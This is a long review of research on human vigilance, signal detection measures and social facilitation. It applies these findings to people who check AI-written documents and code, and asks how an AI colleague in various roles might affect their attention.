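# How working alongside AI affects human vigilance in oversight tasks

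## What vigilance is and how it fails over time

Vigilance, or sustained attention, is the ability to keep watching for rare, unpredictable events over a long period. Psychologists began studying it in radar operators during the Second World War, and have since studied it in airport screeners, factory inspectors, ships' officers and security guards. It now matters in oversight tasks where people check the work of AI systems and must notice when it is wrong. For example, a reviewer at an insurance company might read several hundred AI-written summaries of claims a day and send back any that misstate the claim. Almost all of the summaries are correct, and people find it hard to stay ready for something that rarely happens.

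Suppose her employer presents the AI to her as a colleague. Whether that makes her more or less attentive depends on which of at least four roles the AI has. It may work through its own pile of claims while she works through hers, which makes it what psychologists call a coactor, someone who does the same kind of task alongside another person but independently. It may observe her and log her decisions for a manager. It may be a fellow checker that reads the same summaries and flags any that look doubtful. Or it may be the producer, the system that wrote the summaries.

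The AI affects her differently in each position. A coactor or an observer doesn't change the summaries, so it can only affect her state of mind, by keeping her awake, motivating her to do well, or distracting her. A fellow checker gives her a reason to leave some of the checking to it. A producer that is nearly always right makes errors rare, so she learns to expect none. An experiment on coactors therefore supports few conclusions about producers, even if the same software could fill both positions. Real products mix these positions. A coding agent that writes a change, runs its own tests and then asks for approval in a chat window is both producer and fellow checker, and perhaps company too.

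### Measuring a reviewer's performance

When a summary contains an error, a reviewer either reports it (a hit) or lets it through (a miss). When a summary is correct, she either passes it or reports an error that is not there (a false alarm). Hits alone are not enough to judge her performance, because they can fall for different reasons. Signal detection theory can be used to separate some of these reasons.

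*Beyond detection rate* (Skinner and Giesbrecht, 2025) summarizes signal detection theory. Each item gives the reviewer some evidence that it is wrong. Errors give more evidence on average than correct items do, but the two distributions overlap because some correct items look odd and some wrong ones read smoothly. The reviewer sets a cutoff and reports any item whose evidence exceeds it. Sensitivity (d′) is the distance between the averages of the two distributions and measures how well she tells errors from correct work. The response criterion (c) is the position of the cutoff and measures how much evidence she needs before she reports an item.

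Both come from the hit rate H and the false-alarm rate F. Robison, Flores and Rudd (2026), in *Periodic performance feedback and cognitive ability interactively mitigate the vigilance decrement*, use the standard formulas:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

The function z turns a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 80% becomes 0.842 and 5% becomes −1.645. A c of zero means the reviewer favours neither answer, and a positive c means the reviewer leans towards letting things pass.

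Suppose that early in the day she catches 80% of the errors and wrongly reports 5% of the correct summaries. Her d′ is 0.842 + 1.645 = 2.49, and her c is −½(0.842 − 1.645) = 0.40. On the rough scale in *Vigilance* (See, 2014), a literature review for the US weapons laboratory Sandia, that d′ is on the border between a moderately difficult task and a moderately easy one. Some hours later she catches only 65% of the errors, but she wrongly reports only 2% of the correct summaries. Now her d′ is 0.385 + 2.054 = 2.44, and her c is −½(0.385 − 2.054) = 0.83. Her sensitivity has barely changed, but her criterion has roughly doubled, which means she is more reluctant to report errors but almost as able to tell wrong summaries from correct ones.

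Suppose she reviews 2,000 summaries, 100 of which contain errors. At her early rates, she catches 80 errors and raises 95 false alarms. At her later rates, she catches 65 errors and raises 38 false alarms. She sends back 103 summaries instead of 175, and a larger share of them are wrong (63% against 46%). A manager who sees only the returned summaries might well conclude that her work had improved.

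The same drop in hits could have come about in other ways:

| The reviewer | Hits | False alarms | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 80% | 5% | 2.49 | 0.40 |
| Later, more reluctant to report | 65% | 2% | 2.44 | 0.83 |
| Later, less able to tell errors apart | 65% | 12% | 1.56 | 0.39 |
| Later, unchanged but absent for a fifth of the items | 64% | 4% | 2.11 | 0.70 |

The last row describes a reviewer who is inattentive for one item in five and reports nothing on those items, but performs as well as ever on the rest. Her lapses lower both hits and false alarms. In the formulas, this looks like a mixture of lower sensitivity and a stricter criterion, although her sensitivity and criterion are unchanged when she is paying attention.

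A strict criterion is not always a mistake. Gawron (2019), in *The Watching*, a review for the research organisation MITRE, gives the rule for the best cutoff. The reviewer should report when the evidence favours an error by at least this ratio:

[P(correct) ÷ P(error)] × [(value of a correct pass + cost of a false alarm) ÷ (value of a hit + cost of a miss)]

If 5% of summaries are wrong and all the values and costs are equal, the ratio is 19 to 1. A reviewer who wants to be right as often as possible should then let many doubtful summaries through. The ratio falls to 1 only if the stakes attached to errors are nineteen times those attached to correct items. Letting more through when errors are rare is one way the prevalence effect arises, which is the tendency to miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. A reviewer can therefore drift towards the cutoff that maximises her accuracy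 and away from the one her employer needs.

### Mackworth's clock

The experimental study of vigilance started from a military problem. British airborne radar observers searching the Bay of Biscay for German submarines missed more and more of the blips on their screens as a flight went on, even though they were thoroughly trained and had every reason to try. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why.

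Mackworth built a simulated display that became known as the clock test. As See describes it, a black pointer moved around a clock face with no scale or reference marks, advancing 0.3 inch every second. Occasionally it jumped 0.6 inch. The participant watched for two hours and pressed a key at each double jump. There were about 12 of these per half-hour, according to Gizmodo's *How one man beat the Mackworth Clock*, which works out to one movement in 150. A double jump would be easy to see if the participant were told when to look, so the difficulty was in sustaining attention between jumps.

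Detection fell sharply between the first half-hour and the second and more slowly after that. The US National Academies' chapter *Vigilance and Target Detection* puts the early loss at about 10% after 30 minutes. Hundreds of later experiments repeated the finding. Researchers named it the vigilance decrement, meaning a decline in detection, or in speed of detection, over time on a watching task. In a typical task, at least half of the decline happens within 15 minutes and all of it within 20 to 35. With very demanding displays, the decline starts within the first few minutes.

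Mackworth also tried to prevent the decline. Klein and Feltmate (2025) report in their history of the field, *The vigilance decrement*, that a telephone call in mid-session, a half-hour break, or feedback on performance reduced or removed it, but urging the participant to be especially attentive had no effect. In 1958, Jenkins interrupted people for 30 seconds every five minutes, which markedly reduced both missed targets and the slowing of responses. An AI companion that breaks up the session or tells the reviewer how she is doing has something in common with the conditions that worked, while a reminder to stay alert is closer to the urging that failed.

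### Explanations of the decrement, and what each implies for a companion

Researchers have proposed about a dozen theories of the vigilance decrement, and Klein and Feltmate doubt that any single one will explain all the facts. But the theories differ in what they imply about the effect of having company, so they help in interpreting the later experiments.

According to the resource-depletion account, watching is hard work that uses up a limited mental capacity faster than it recovers. In 2014, See considered this the best supported theory. Three findings support it: performance often declines faster when targets are harder to distinguish, vigilance tasks leave people stressed and tired, and blood flow in the frontal cortex changes as performance declines. If depletion fully explains the decline, a companion who makes the task more engaging can raise a reviewer's performance by leading her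 to devote more of her capacity to it, but her performance should still decline at the usual rate. Only rest would slow the decline, so a companion could help by taking over for a while. A companion who demanded conversation might speed up the depletion.

Other explanations attribute lapses in vigilance to understimulation, in which a monotonous task lowers alertness and lets thoughts drift. Esterman and Rothlein (2019), in *Models of sustained attention*, review evidence that attention works best at an intermediate level of arousal. People whose minds were wandering tended to have small pupils, a sign of low arousal. People distracted by something around them tended to have large pupils, and both groups responded more slowly. The threat of an electric shock improved sustained attention and made it steadier. On this view, an AI companion helps a drowsy reviewer but may well harm one who is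 already tense or overloaded. However, Gawron cites Warm, Dember and Hancock, who concluded from a series of experiments that underload is a myth and that vigilance tasks are demanding and frustrating. A dull task can be both boring and tiring, which is partly why these two accounts have been so hard to separate.

A third group of theories attributes the decline to motivation and control. In the resource-control account, capacity stays constant, but the mind always tends to wander, and the control that keeps it on the task weakens with time. In the opportunity-cost account, people continually weigh the task against other things they could do or think about. As they keep watching, the task seems less rewarding and the alternatives more attractive, which they feel as boredom.

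Drody, Pereira and colleagues (2025), in *Inattention over time-on-task*, tested the opportunity-cost idea by letting participants switch an unrelated video on or off whenever they liked during a task. Participants saw a letter every two and a half seconds for about 20 minutes and pressed a key when it matched the one before. In an earlier, similar experiment, the share of people with the video playing had risen from about 18% at the start to 37% at the end. Drody and colleagues reanalysed data in which the experimenters had told half of the participants that they could leave early if they did well. Those participants had the video on for a median of 15 trials, against roughly 212 of 468 for the others. Their use of the video also increased more slowly over the session, and a new experiment produced the same pattern. It would be odd for people to take on a second activity as they tire if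 they were simply running out of capacity.

Under the opportunity-cost account, an AI whose presence makes the reviewer feel that the checking matters, or that somebody will notice the result, raises the value of the task and should reduce the decline in vigilance. An AI that is good company raises the value of the alternatives instead, so a chatty assistant in the corner of the screen would have an effect much like the video's.

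Robison and colleagues tested depletion directly, using feedback. They showed 595 students a stream of grey characters on a patterned background, each for 40 milliseconds, about one a second for nine minutes. The students pressed a key for a zero and ignored the letter D and its mirror image. Everyone had a ten-second break between blocks, but half also saw their accuracy for the block they had just finished. Over five blocks, d′ fell by 0.17 per block without feedback and by 0.03 with it. The feedback group had no extra rest, so depletion alone cannot explain why its performance declined less. Part of the difference came from a jump in performance after students first saw their score, and nine minutes is very short for a vigilance task. Still, other studies support this conclusion. Esterman and Rothlein found that the promise of a reward eliminated the decrement, and Robison and colleagues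 cite several experiments in which even false feedback, unrelated to people's performance, was beneficial. False feedback gave people no useful information, so its benefit must have come from engagement.

Another explanation is that participants' expectations change, which affects only their readiness to report. Participants usually begin a session by overestimating how common targets are. As they learn the true rate, they report less often, until the number of reports roughly matches the number of targets. In 1978, Craig found strong support for this in the results of 30 published studies. Gawron describes a version called the "vicious circle" hypothesis, in which a watcher with a strict criterion misses weak signals, concludes that signals are rarer than they are, and becomes stricter still. If expectation is the mechanism, a companion would matter only if it changed the reviewer's beliefs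 about how many errors there are to find. A fellow checker that kept announcing errors would make her readier to report, and a producer with a reputation for accuracy would make her less ready.

An experiment on company and attention that reports only average performance over a session cannot show whether a companion slowed the decline. The companion may have improved performance throughout the session without changing the rate of decline, which would be compatible with every one of these theories.

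### Sensitivity, criterion or lapses

Researchers agree that hits fall over time. Ever since they first applied signal detection theory to vigilance, they have disagreed about which row in the table above describes the fall. In 1963, Broadbent and Gregory concluded that time on task made people stricter about reporting a signal but did not change d′. In the same year, J. F. Mackworth and Taylor found that d′ declined when participants watched for brief pauses in a moving clock hand. Klein and Feltmate trace the disagreement from there to the present.

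Parasuraman argued in 1979 that sensitivity declines only when items come quickly and the observer has to compare each one with a standard held in memory. In one experiment, participants listened to 15 or 30 sounds a minute. Some listened for a tone hidden in a burst of noise, which they could detect from the sound alone. Others heard only tones and listened for one slightly louder than usual, so they had to remember the usual loudness. Hits and false alarms declined in every condition, which indicates a stricter criterion, but d′, the measure of sensitivity, declined only for the louder tones at the fast pace. A 1995 meta-analysis by See and others found that sensitivity declined in a wider range of tasks, with an average loss of 0.71 in standardised units across 138 conditions from 42 studies.

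Thomson, Besner and Smilek challenged this result in 2016 because people in vigilance experiments rarely raise false alarms. A stricter criterion should reduce both hits and false alarms. If false alarms are already near zero, they can barely fall, and the formulas then show a loss of sensitivity that may not exist. Suppose a reviewer raises no false alarms, early or late, and the analyst enters 1% instead of zero, as is common because z(0) is infinite. If her hits fall from 80% to 65%, her d′ appears to drop from 3.17 to 2.71, even though she may only have adopted a stricter criterion.

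In their experiment, people responded to words for four-legged animals. For one group, some of the other words named animals without four legs, which tempted people into false alarms. Sensitivity seemed to decline when the researchers analysed all the words together, but not when they compared the targets only with the tempting words. The shift to a stricter criterion appeared in both analyses. Fraulini et al. (2017), in *A critical examination of the research and theoretical underpinnings*, replied that the argument had problems of theory, method and procedure. Klein and Feltmate agree with Fraulini et al. that the argument left out much of the older literature, and add that it concerned only "modern" tasks, which tend to be short and easy.

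Hit and false-alarm rates are two numbers, too few to estimate sensitivity, criterion, lapses and guessing at once. To separate them, a newer method varies the strength of the signal from trial to trial and plots how often people report a target at each strength, which produces an S-shaped curve. The curve shifts sideways if people become stricter about reporting a target, and becomes less steep if they lose sensitivity. Its top drops if they lapse more often, because they miss even obvious targets, and its bottom moves if they change how often they guess "yes".

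McCarley and Yamani introduced the method to vigilance research in 2021 and found evidence of all three changes: a stricter criterion, more lapses and some loss of sensitivity. Later studies found less support for the loss of sensitivity. In an online replication, *A hierarchical Bayesian analysis of psychometric curve changes in a vigilance task*, Gyles, Yamani and McCarley (2021) found decisive evidence for lapses, strong evidence for a stricter criterion and only anecdotal evidence for lower sensitivity. A preregistered replication by Inman, Sato and colleagues (2023), *Bias and Lapses Control Vigilance Decrement but Not Sensitivity, Again*, attributed most of the decrement to criterion and lapses. When Román-Caballero and others applied the curves to a large existing dataset that had seemed to show declining sensitivity, they found evidence for lapses instead.

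The most direct test is *Deconstructing the Vigilance Decrement*, in which 356 participants judged the distance between two small marks in flickering visual noise, at a forced pace of 40 trials a minute. The researchers chose these conditions to encourage a loss of sensitivity. They found decisive evidence against such a loss, and decisive evidence for a stricter criterion, more lapses and fewer "yes" guesses. They also reanalysed an earlier study that had reported a loss of sensitivity and traced that result to a badly specified model.

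In *Criterion shifts, not declines in sensitivity, characterize the vigilance decrement*, Skinner, Cook and colleagues (2026) had participants classify every image in a stream as short or long, so a failure to answer could not be mistaken for a "no". Over blocks of about five minutes, the criterion rose, but sensitivity (d′) did not change reliably. Participants also failed to answer more often, but this did not account for the change in criterion.

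Robison and colleagues (2026) did find a clear fall in d′. A stricter criterion should reduce both hits and false alarms, but in their data only hits fell, and false alarms if anything rose slightly. However, their measure uses only hits and false alarms, so it is open to the objections about lapses and rare false alarms. Klein and Feltmate, who reviewed 75 years of vigilance research, accept that many reported losses of sensitivity may be artefacts, but think it unwarranted to conclude that no kind of vigil produces a real loss. That seems right, though on balance recent evidence favours criterion shifts and lapses as the explanation for the decline in hits.

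This is fairly good news for oversight roles. A reviewer who can no longer tell errors from correct work needs rest or a replacement, but one who still can, and has become reluctant to report errors or inattentive for stretches, may respond to changes in what she expects to find, in the consequences she faces for a miss or a false alarm, and in how the session is broken up. A colleague's presence could shift her criterion for reporting errors in either direction. If she worries about looking foolish, she will probably report less, and if she worries about answering for a missed error, she will report more. Researchers who counted only hits would record the first as lost vigilance and the second as a gain, though her attention might be the same in both. The review *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* finds that studies in the field still rely too heavily on hit rates, accuracy and simple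 reaction times.

### From laboratory watches to documents and code

The laboratory tasks are more like monitoring radar than reviewing an AI's work. See lists their defining features: a continuous task of at least 30 minutes, weak signals that an alerted observer can perceive clearly, no warning of when the signals will come, and responses that do not affect what appears next. Many recent experiments are shorter than 30 minutes. Reviewing an AI's documents or code differs from these tasks in several ways, and the differences may not all affect vigilance in the same direction.

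The first difference from laboratory tasks is that an error in a document stays on the page. Mackworth's double jump was over in a moment, and the characters in the experiment by Robison and colleagues lasted 40 milliseconds. Broadbent concluded in 1971 that detections do not decline with time when signals do not vanish. A reviewer also sets her own pace, can reread a paragraph, and can put two versions side by side, where a laboratory participant would have to rely on memory. These differences should make the classic decrement weaker in review work. But a reviewer who sets her own pace can also fail by going faster. Experiments with a forced pace of 40 items a minute leave no room to skim, so they cannot show how much people skim when nothing prevents it.

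Review also depends on meaning, while most vigilance research has used signals defined by brightness, loudness or position. In *Computational Modeling Reveals Minimal Vigilance Changes in a Cognitive Monitoring Task*, Gyles, Yamani and McCarley call the results for tasks with symbols "wildly inconsistent". In a 1984 experiment, people compared pairs of digits. Detection declined over time when the rule was simple and improved when it was more complicated, but other researchers later failed to reproduce the improvement. Gyles and colleagues designed a cleaner test. Every second and a half, participants saw a column of four three-digit numbers and judged whether they came from the higher or the lower of two overlapping distributions. One column in five was a signal. Between the first four minutes and the last four, lapses increased and "yes" guesses became rarer, but people also estimated the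 averages more precisely. These changes partly cancelled out, and their effect on what people reported was small. The task is closer to reading an AI's figures than watching a clock is, but it is still very different from reading an argument or a program.

However, performance can be poor even when the decrement is small. Adams and others had people monitor between 6 and 36 sources at once, for several hours in some cases, and found little or no decline. But the participants missed many signals from the beginning.

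More realistic studies have mixed results. See describes a study in which researchers inserted simulated aircraft tracks into the live display of the North American air defence system. Vigilance declined with time on task only among operators on the midnight shift. In another study, 42 working camera operators watched 90 minutes of footage from diamond-processing plants. About 23% lost concentration in the first half-hour, 60% in the second and 50% in the third, so their attention fluctuated rather than declining steadily. A large field trial in breast screening varied the order in which the second of two readers saw the images, so that the two readers were fresh for different cases, but this did not increase the number of cancers found.

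Two other differences are harder to correct for. First, participants in a vigilance experiment know exactly what a target looks like, whereas someone reviewing code does not know what the bug will be, and may read the faulty line with full attention and still not see why it is wrong. A count of missed errors does not distinguish this kind of miss from a lapse in vigilance. Second, the observer's responses in the laboratory do not affect which items appear next. In the insurance office, when the reviewer sends a summary back, someone may correct the instructions that produced it, making later errors rarer. The better she does her job, the more it resembles Mackworth's clock test, in which targets were rare.

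## How the presence of another person affects sustained attention

For more than a century, psychologists have studied how the presence of other people affects performance. They call this effect social facilitation, even when performance gets worse. The classic finding is that people do better on easy tasks and worse on hard ones when others are present. It isn't obvious whether watching for rare errors counts as easy or hard, because each decision may be easy while staying ready for the next one is hard.

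Almost all of this research is about human company. The other person may work alongside the participant, as a coactor, or watch, as an observer. Someone who judges the work, or might, is called an evaluative presence, and someone who is simply nearby is called a mere presence. Much of the debate is about whether mere presence is enough to change performance.

### Arousal, fear of judgement and divided attention

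Robert Zajonc proposed the most influential explanation of how other people's presence affects performance in 1965. *Social Facilitation*, a handbook chapter by Seitchik, Brown and Harkins (2015), describes his theory that the presence of others raises arousal, which strengthens the dominant response, the one a person is most likely to give. The presence of others therefore improves performance on simple or well-practised tasks, where that response is usually right, and worsens it on complex or unfamiliar ones, where it is usually wrong.

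Nearly all the summaries the insurance reviewer checks are correct, so her dominant response is to pass them. If Zajonc is right, another person's presence should make her pass them even more readily. She would then raise fewer false alarms but also catch fewer errors, which is a stricter response criterion (c).

Cottrell argued in 1968 that performing in front of others arouses people because they have learned to expect praise or criticism, not simply because others are present. Cottrell and colleagues tested the idea on 45 students with a task that set practised verbal habits against one another. Two spectators strengthened the students' dominant responses, but two people who were present without watching did not. On this account, the reviewer's behaviour should depend on what she thinks the other person can see and would judge her for.

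Baron's explanation is that other people are distracting. The reviewer wants to attend to both the work and her companion, and this conflict can overload her. Overload narrows her attention to the most important cues, so she may still do well on a task that requires only a few, but she will miss some on a task that requires many. Comparing a summary with a long claim file requires many cues, so Baron's theory is the least encouraging of the three for document review.

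Harkins later proposed that the prospect of evaluation makes people try harder. They produce the dominant response more strongly, but they also correct it if they realise it is wrong and have time. A reviewer who works at her own pace usually has that time. Seitchik and colleagues conclude that psychologists are no closer to isolating the process than a hundred years ago.

### The size of the effect

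*Social facilitation* (Bond and Titus, 1983) combined 241 studies with nearly 24,000 participants. In a typical experiment, the presence of others explained between 0.3% and 3% of the variance in performance. If the groups are of equal size, their averages differ by roughly 0.11 to 0.35 standard deviations. A randomly chosen person with others present would then outperform a randomly chosen person alone about 53% to 60% of the time, where 50% would mean no effect.

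The presence of others made people faster at simple tasks, but slower and less accurate at complex ones. It also made them slightly more accurate at simple tasks, though Bond and Titus warned that unpublished null results could account for this gain. Two of their other findings fit the theories poorly. The presence of others raised physiological arousal only during complex tasks, whereas Zajonc expected it to do so generally. The effects were also surprisingly unrelated to people's apprehension about evaluation, which is the core of Cottrell's account.

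A more recent meta-analysis by van Meurs, Greve and Strauss (2022) covers 82 studies and 7,008 people, but only tasks involving movement. The presence of other people generally improved performance on tasks that depend on physical conditioning, but results were mixed for tasks that require coordination under time and precision pressure. These findings provide little evidence about how other people's presence affects reading documents.

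Many of these experiments also had a poor control condition. In 96 of the 241 studies, the experimenter was in the room with the participant who was supposedly alone, and in 52 of those the participant could see the experimenter. Even a participant in an empty room usually knows that someone will look at the results. In 1993 Guerin searched 313 studies for good tests of mere presence and accepted 18, of which 11 found an effect. Seitchik and colleagues consider even those criteria too loose. By their count, only four of the experiments that measured performance minimized the prospect of evaluation. All four supported an effect of mere presence, and Harkins, who co-wrote the chapter, ran two of them.

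The founding experiments have a mixed record too. In 1898 Norman Triplett reported that children wound fishing reels faster in competition than alone. Vaughan, Grady and colleagues note in *Social Facilitation*, a teaching chapter on the replication record, that a 2005 reanalysis found at most a marginal effect in Triplett's data. A preregistered repeat in 2025 with more than 400 children found that they were faster together. Zajonc's well-known experiment with cockroaches has fared worse. In a 2020 repeat, the cockroaches were slower in company on both simple and complex courses.

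### Supervisors, coactors and bystanders during a watch

Some of the earliest research on how another person's presence affects vigilance took place in the US military. Bergum and Lehr found in the early 1960s that soldiers watching for a missing light in a series detected more when superior officers monitored them. Soldiers who worked in pairs with a peer showed no such gain, but their task was fairly easy and they were allowed to talk.

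Victoria Claypoole and James Szalma at the University of Central Florida ran most of the recent experiments. In *Social Norms And Cognitive Performance*, Claypoole and Szalma (2015) predicted that a supervisor would improve overall performance and reduce the vigilance decrement, but add some workload and stress. In *Examining Social Facilitation In Vigilance*, Claypoole and Szalma (2017) mainly found that people raised fewer false alarms and responded faster with a supervisory figure present. They did not report a smaller decrement.

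In *Independent Coactors May Improve Performance And Lower Workload*, Claypoole and Szalma (2018) had 100 people do a 24-minute vigilance task, either alone or beside a coactor who was secretly working for the experimenters. Those with a coactor raised a smaller proportion of false alarms. They also found the work less demanding, the opposite of what Claypoole and Szalma had predicted. The two groups did not differ in stress.

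Claypoole and Szalma (2018), in *Facilitating Sustained Attention*, compared the effects of an observer who evaluates performance with those of a mere bystander. They had 132 people do a 24-minute cognitive task. The evaluative observer significantly reduced false alarms compared with working alone, but the bystander did not significantly improve performance. If people respond mainly to the prospect of judgement, an AI companion should have little effect on a reviewer who doesn't believe it can judge her.

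However, the experiment was too small to rule out an effect of mere presence. If the three groups were equal, each had 44 people. Even if the effect were as large as the upper end of Bond and Titus's range, comparing two such groups would detect it only a little over a third of the time. One of Harkins's 1987 experiments suggests that mere presence does have an effect. Harkins convinced half of the participants that nobody could evaluate their work, during the experiment or afterwards. On a vigilance task, people beside a coactor still did better than people alone, and people who expected evaluation did better than those who did not.

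*Peer Presence Effects on Eye Movements and Attentional Performance* (Tricoche, Ferrand-Verdejo and colleagues, 2020) tested people in the presence of friends, colleagues, siblings and partners instead of strangers. The companion sat nearby filling in questionnaires and could not see the participant's performance. In one task, the participant watched 800 letter-like shapes, one a second for about 13 minutes, and responded to the targets. Company had no significant effect on this task or on a visual search task. In an eye-movement test, company made people faster on a simple version and slower on a complicated one. The groups were again small, at about 20 people each, and 30% of the shapes were targets, far more than in most oversight tasks.

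Zajonc's classic theory predicts that the effect of another person's presence depends on how difficult the task is. A 2018 doctoral dissertation from the University of Central Florida tested this for vigilance in three experiments. Several forms of social presence, including coaction and electronic monitoring, improved performance regardless of difficulty. But the experiments made the task harder by presenting items faster, which leaves the usual response as likely to be correct as before. Zajonc's prediction about difficult tasks concerns those in which the usual response is wrong, so a fast stream of easy items may not be difficult in his sense.

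*Socially alerted cognition evoked by a confederate's mere presence* (Steinborn and Huestegge, 2019) varied difficulty using a task closer to ordinary mental work. Eighty students checked sums, some with two numbers and some with four or more. For half of the students, the experimenter stayed in the room during alternate blocks, reading a book and glancing up about every 30 seconds. Everyone got faster with practice, but on the hard sums the students with company sped up by about 220 milliseconds between the two kinds of block, compared with about 50 for those who were always alone. Errors did not change. The gain was larger on hard sums than on easy ones, the reverse of the classic pattern. It came mostly from the slowest responses, which suggests that company reduced brief lapses of attention, identified in recent research as one of the main causes of the vigilance decrement.

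In *The Independence And Interdependence Of Coacting Observers In Regard To Performance Efficiency* (Funke, Warm and colleagues, 2016), people watched a simulated drone-control display for aircraft on collision paths, either alone or in pairs whose members worked independently. The pairs detected significantly more collisions than single observers. But if each member of a pair independently detects 70% of the signals, at least one of them will detect 91%, even if neither is more attentive than usual. Comparing a pair's combined score with an individual's therefore does not show that company made anyone more attentive. The finding about stress is clearer. People in pairs were less distressed afterwards than people who watched alone, and their workload was about the same.

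### What "improved performance" means

Fewer false alarms may or may not mean better vigilance. Suppose that the insurance reviewer is working alone, at the rates she had at the start of her day. Her manager then sits down behind her, and her false alarms fall from 5% to 2%. This could have happened in at least two ways:

| The reviewer | Hits | False alarms | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 80% | 5% | 2.49 | 0.40 |
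| Watched, better at telling errors from correct work | 80% | 2% | 2.90 | 0.61 |
| Watched, only more reluctant to report | 67% | 2% | 2.49 | 0.81 |

In the last row, her sensitivity (d′) is unchanged, but she misses 33 of every 100 errors instead of 20. If missed errors matter most, her employer would be worse off with her manager in the room. Zajonc's theory predicts this result for a task in which the usual response is to let things pass.

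Claypoole and Szalma describe the fall in false alarms as an improvement in all three experiments, and in the comparison of mere with evaluative presence they call it an improvement in detection. They reported no increase in hits in any of the three. If hits stayed the same while false alarms fell, people became better at telling targets from other items. But a moderate loss of hits is easy to overlook when targets are rare. With 20 targets in a session, each miss lowers a person's hit rate by five percentage points. These experiments are good evidence that a human evaluator makes people raise fewer false alarms, but only weak evidence that one helps them catch more errors.

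An older experiment, *Feedback effects and social facilitation of vigilance performance* (Klinger, 1969), provides better evidence on hits. In it, 48 male students watched a flashing light for 50 minutes and had to press a switch for each of 20 flashes that were slightly brighter than the rest. Each student did this once alone and once beside another student with his own light. For half of them, a buzzer sounded whenever they missed a bright flash, so in the paired session each could hear the other's misses. The rest had no buzzers and could not tell how their partner was doing.

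Company made no difference without buzzers, when students missed an average of 4.5 flashes alone and 4.3 in pairs. With buzzers, they missed 2.5 alone and 1.4 in pairs. The buzzer also sounded when a student was alone, so feedback on his own performance cannot explain the difference between 2.5 and 1.4. Students in pairs did not raise more false alarms, so they were not simply pressing the switch more often. Here, at least, company seems to have improved detection itself. The evidence that this effect depended on the buzzers is weaker. The effect of company was statistically clear with buzzers and absent without them, but the difference between those two results fell short of the usual threshold for significance.

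Klinger also found that, with buzzers, the presence of a companion reduced misses by a similar amount in each third of the watch. This suggests that a companion raises performance from the start but does not change the decrement. With only six bright flashes in each 15-minute period, the experiment could easily have missed a modest change in the rate of decline. It still provides more direct evidence about the decrement than the later studies of supervisors and coactors.

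Yuki Miyazaki calculated both sensitivity and criterion in two papers. In one of them, *Increasing Visual Search Accuracy by Being Watched* (2013), students judged whether a letter T was present among 15 similar shapes. Half of the displays contained one. In some sessions the experimenter watched them from the next booth through two video cameras, and in others opaque fabric covered the cameras. Watched students took longer and missed fewer targets. Their criterion moved towards reporting a target, while their sensitivity (d′) rose from 2.52 to 2.68, which was not statistically significant. The results were much the same for students who thought that somebody would watch a recording later. In a further experiment, being watched added more time when there were more shapes to examine, which suggests that people searched more thoroughly instead of merely hesitating before they answered.

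People chose when to move on from each display, up to a limit of ten seconds. Document reviewers also choose when to move on, so the result suggests that an observer may discourage them from skimming. However, the sessions were short, and half of all displays contained a target.

Miyazaki (2015), in *Influence of being videotaped on the prevalence effect during visual search*, tested whether being filmed helps people find rare targets. One hundred students looked for tools among toys, fruit, clothes and birds, as a baggage screener might look for weapons. When only 2% of displays contained a tool, students missed 33.4% of the tools if nobody was filming them and 30.7% if they believed that a stranger would later analyse the film. Each student saw ten tools in that condition, so the difference was about one tool for every four students. When half of the displays contained a tool, students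 missed only about 6%. The rarity of the tools therefore affected the miss rate about ten times as much as being filmed did.

Miyazaki attributes the benefit to a change in the criterion, because that change was significant (p = 0.035) and the change in d′ was not (p = 0.068). These p-values are too close to support a sharp distinction. d′ was slightly higher in every condition when students were being filmed, so they may also have become a little better at telling tools from other objects.

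Another person's presence reduced false alarms in Florida but reduced misses in the experiments by Klinger and Miyazaki. People may try to avoid whichever mistakes the other person is likely to notice. In an ordinary watching task, a bystander can see a key press but cannot easily see a miss, whereas Klinger's buzzers sounded for every miss but not for false alarms. Miyazaki's results fit this explanation less well, because the observer was watching the students' behaviour, and the students may have reduced misses simply because misses were their most common mistake. None of these experiments varied which mistakes the observer could see, so the explanation remains a guess.

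If this is right, the effect of a manager's presence in the insurance office depends on which of the reviewer's mistakes he can see. If he hears about summaries she returned by mistake (false alarms) but not about errors she let through, his presence would teach her to return fewer summaries. To improve her detection of errors, he would need a way to find out what she had missed, and she would need to know that he had one.

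### When being watched does harm

The prospect of being judged can motivate people, but it can also take up some of the attention they need for the task. Researchers tested this on 54 students at Aix-Marseille University in France using the Simon task, a standard measure of executive control (the ability to direct attention deliberately and override automatic responses). Students pressed a right-hand button for a red light and a left-hand button for a green one, or the reverse. The light could appear on either side, and people tend to press the button on the same side as the light. When the correct button is on the opposite side, they have to suppress that impulse, which slows them down.

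Two days after a long training session alone, the students repeated the task either alone or with a fellow student or the experimenter in the room. The other person sat opposite the participant and watched them 60% of the time. Responses slowed by 21 milliseconds for students who were alone and 23 for those with a fellow student, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They slowed by 30 milliseconds for those with the experimenter, which was significantly more.

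Being watched harmed the performance of students with a larger working memory (the capacity to hold and use information in mind). When alone, these students were better at suppressing the impulse than those with a smaller working memory, but when the experimenter was watching, they were worse at it and made more errors. They also reported more distraction, though no more anxiety. The researchers think that people with more capacity are more likely to attend to both the task and the observer because they can do so at the same time.

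A difference of nine milliseconds on a button-pressing task would not matter in an office, and each group had fewer than 20 people. But a reviewer needs executive control to resist her first impulse to accept an AI-written summary that reads smoothly. If an evaluator's presence weakens that control, she may work harder under supervision and still let through the most plausible errors.

In both the French experiment and Steinborn and Huestegge's, the experimenter's presence affected performance, but in opposite directions. The tasks differed, and so did the amount of watching. A companion who reads a book and looks up twice a minute may be enough to keep someone alert, while one who watches more than half of the time may distract them. Nobody has yet shown how much watching keeps people alert without distracting them.

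People also differ in how they respond. In *Facilitation or impairment*, a preregistered experiment, 43 people did a memory task at several levels of difficulty, with and without social evaluation. Some became faster and more accurate under evaluation and others became less accurate, regardless of difficulty. Measures of positive and negative stress did not explain the difference. The average effect in such a group could be close to zero even if evaluation substantially affected almost everyone.

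Personality may account for some of this variation. In *Exploring the Effects of Extraversion on Social Facilitation and Vigilance Task Performance*, 39 people did a 24-minute vigilance task alone, with a bystander or with an evaluator. More extraverted participants detected fewer targets and had lower sensitivity. With about 13 people per condition, the study is too small to show whether another person's presence affects extraverts and introverts differently.

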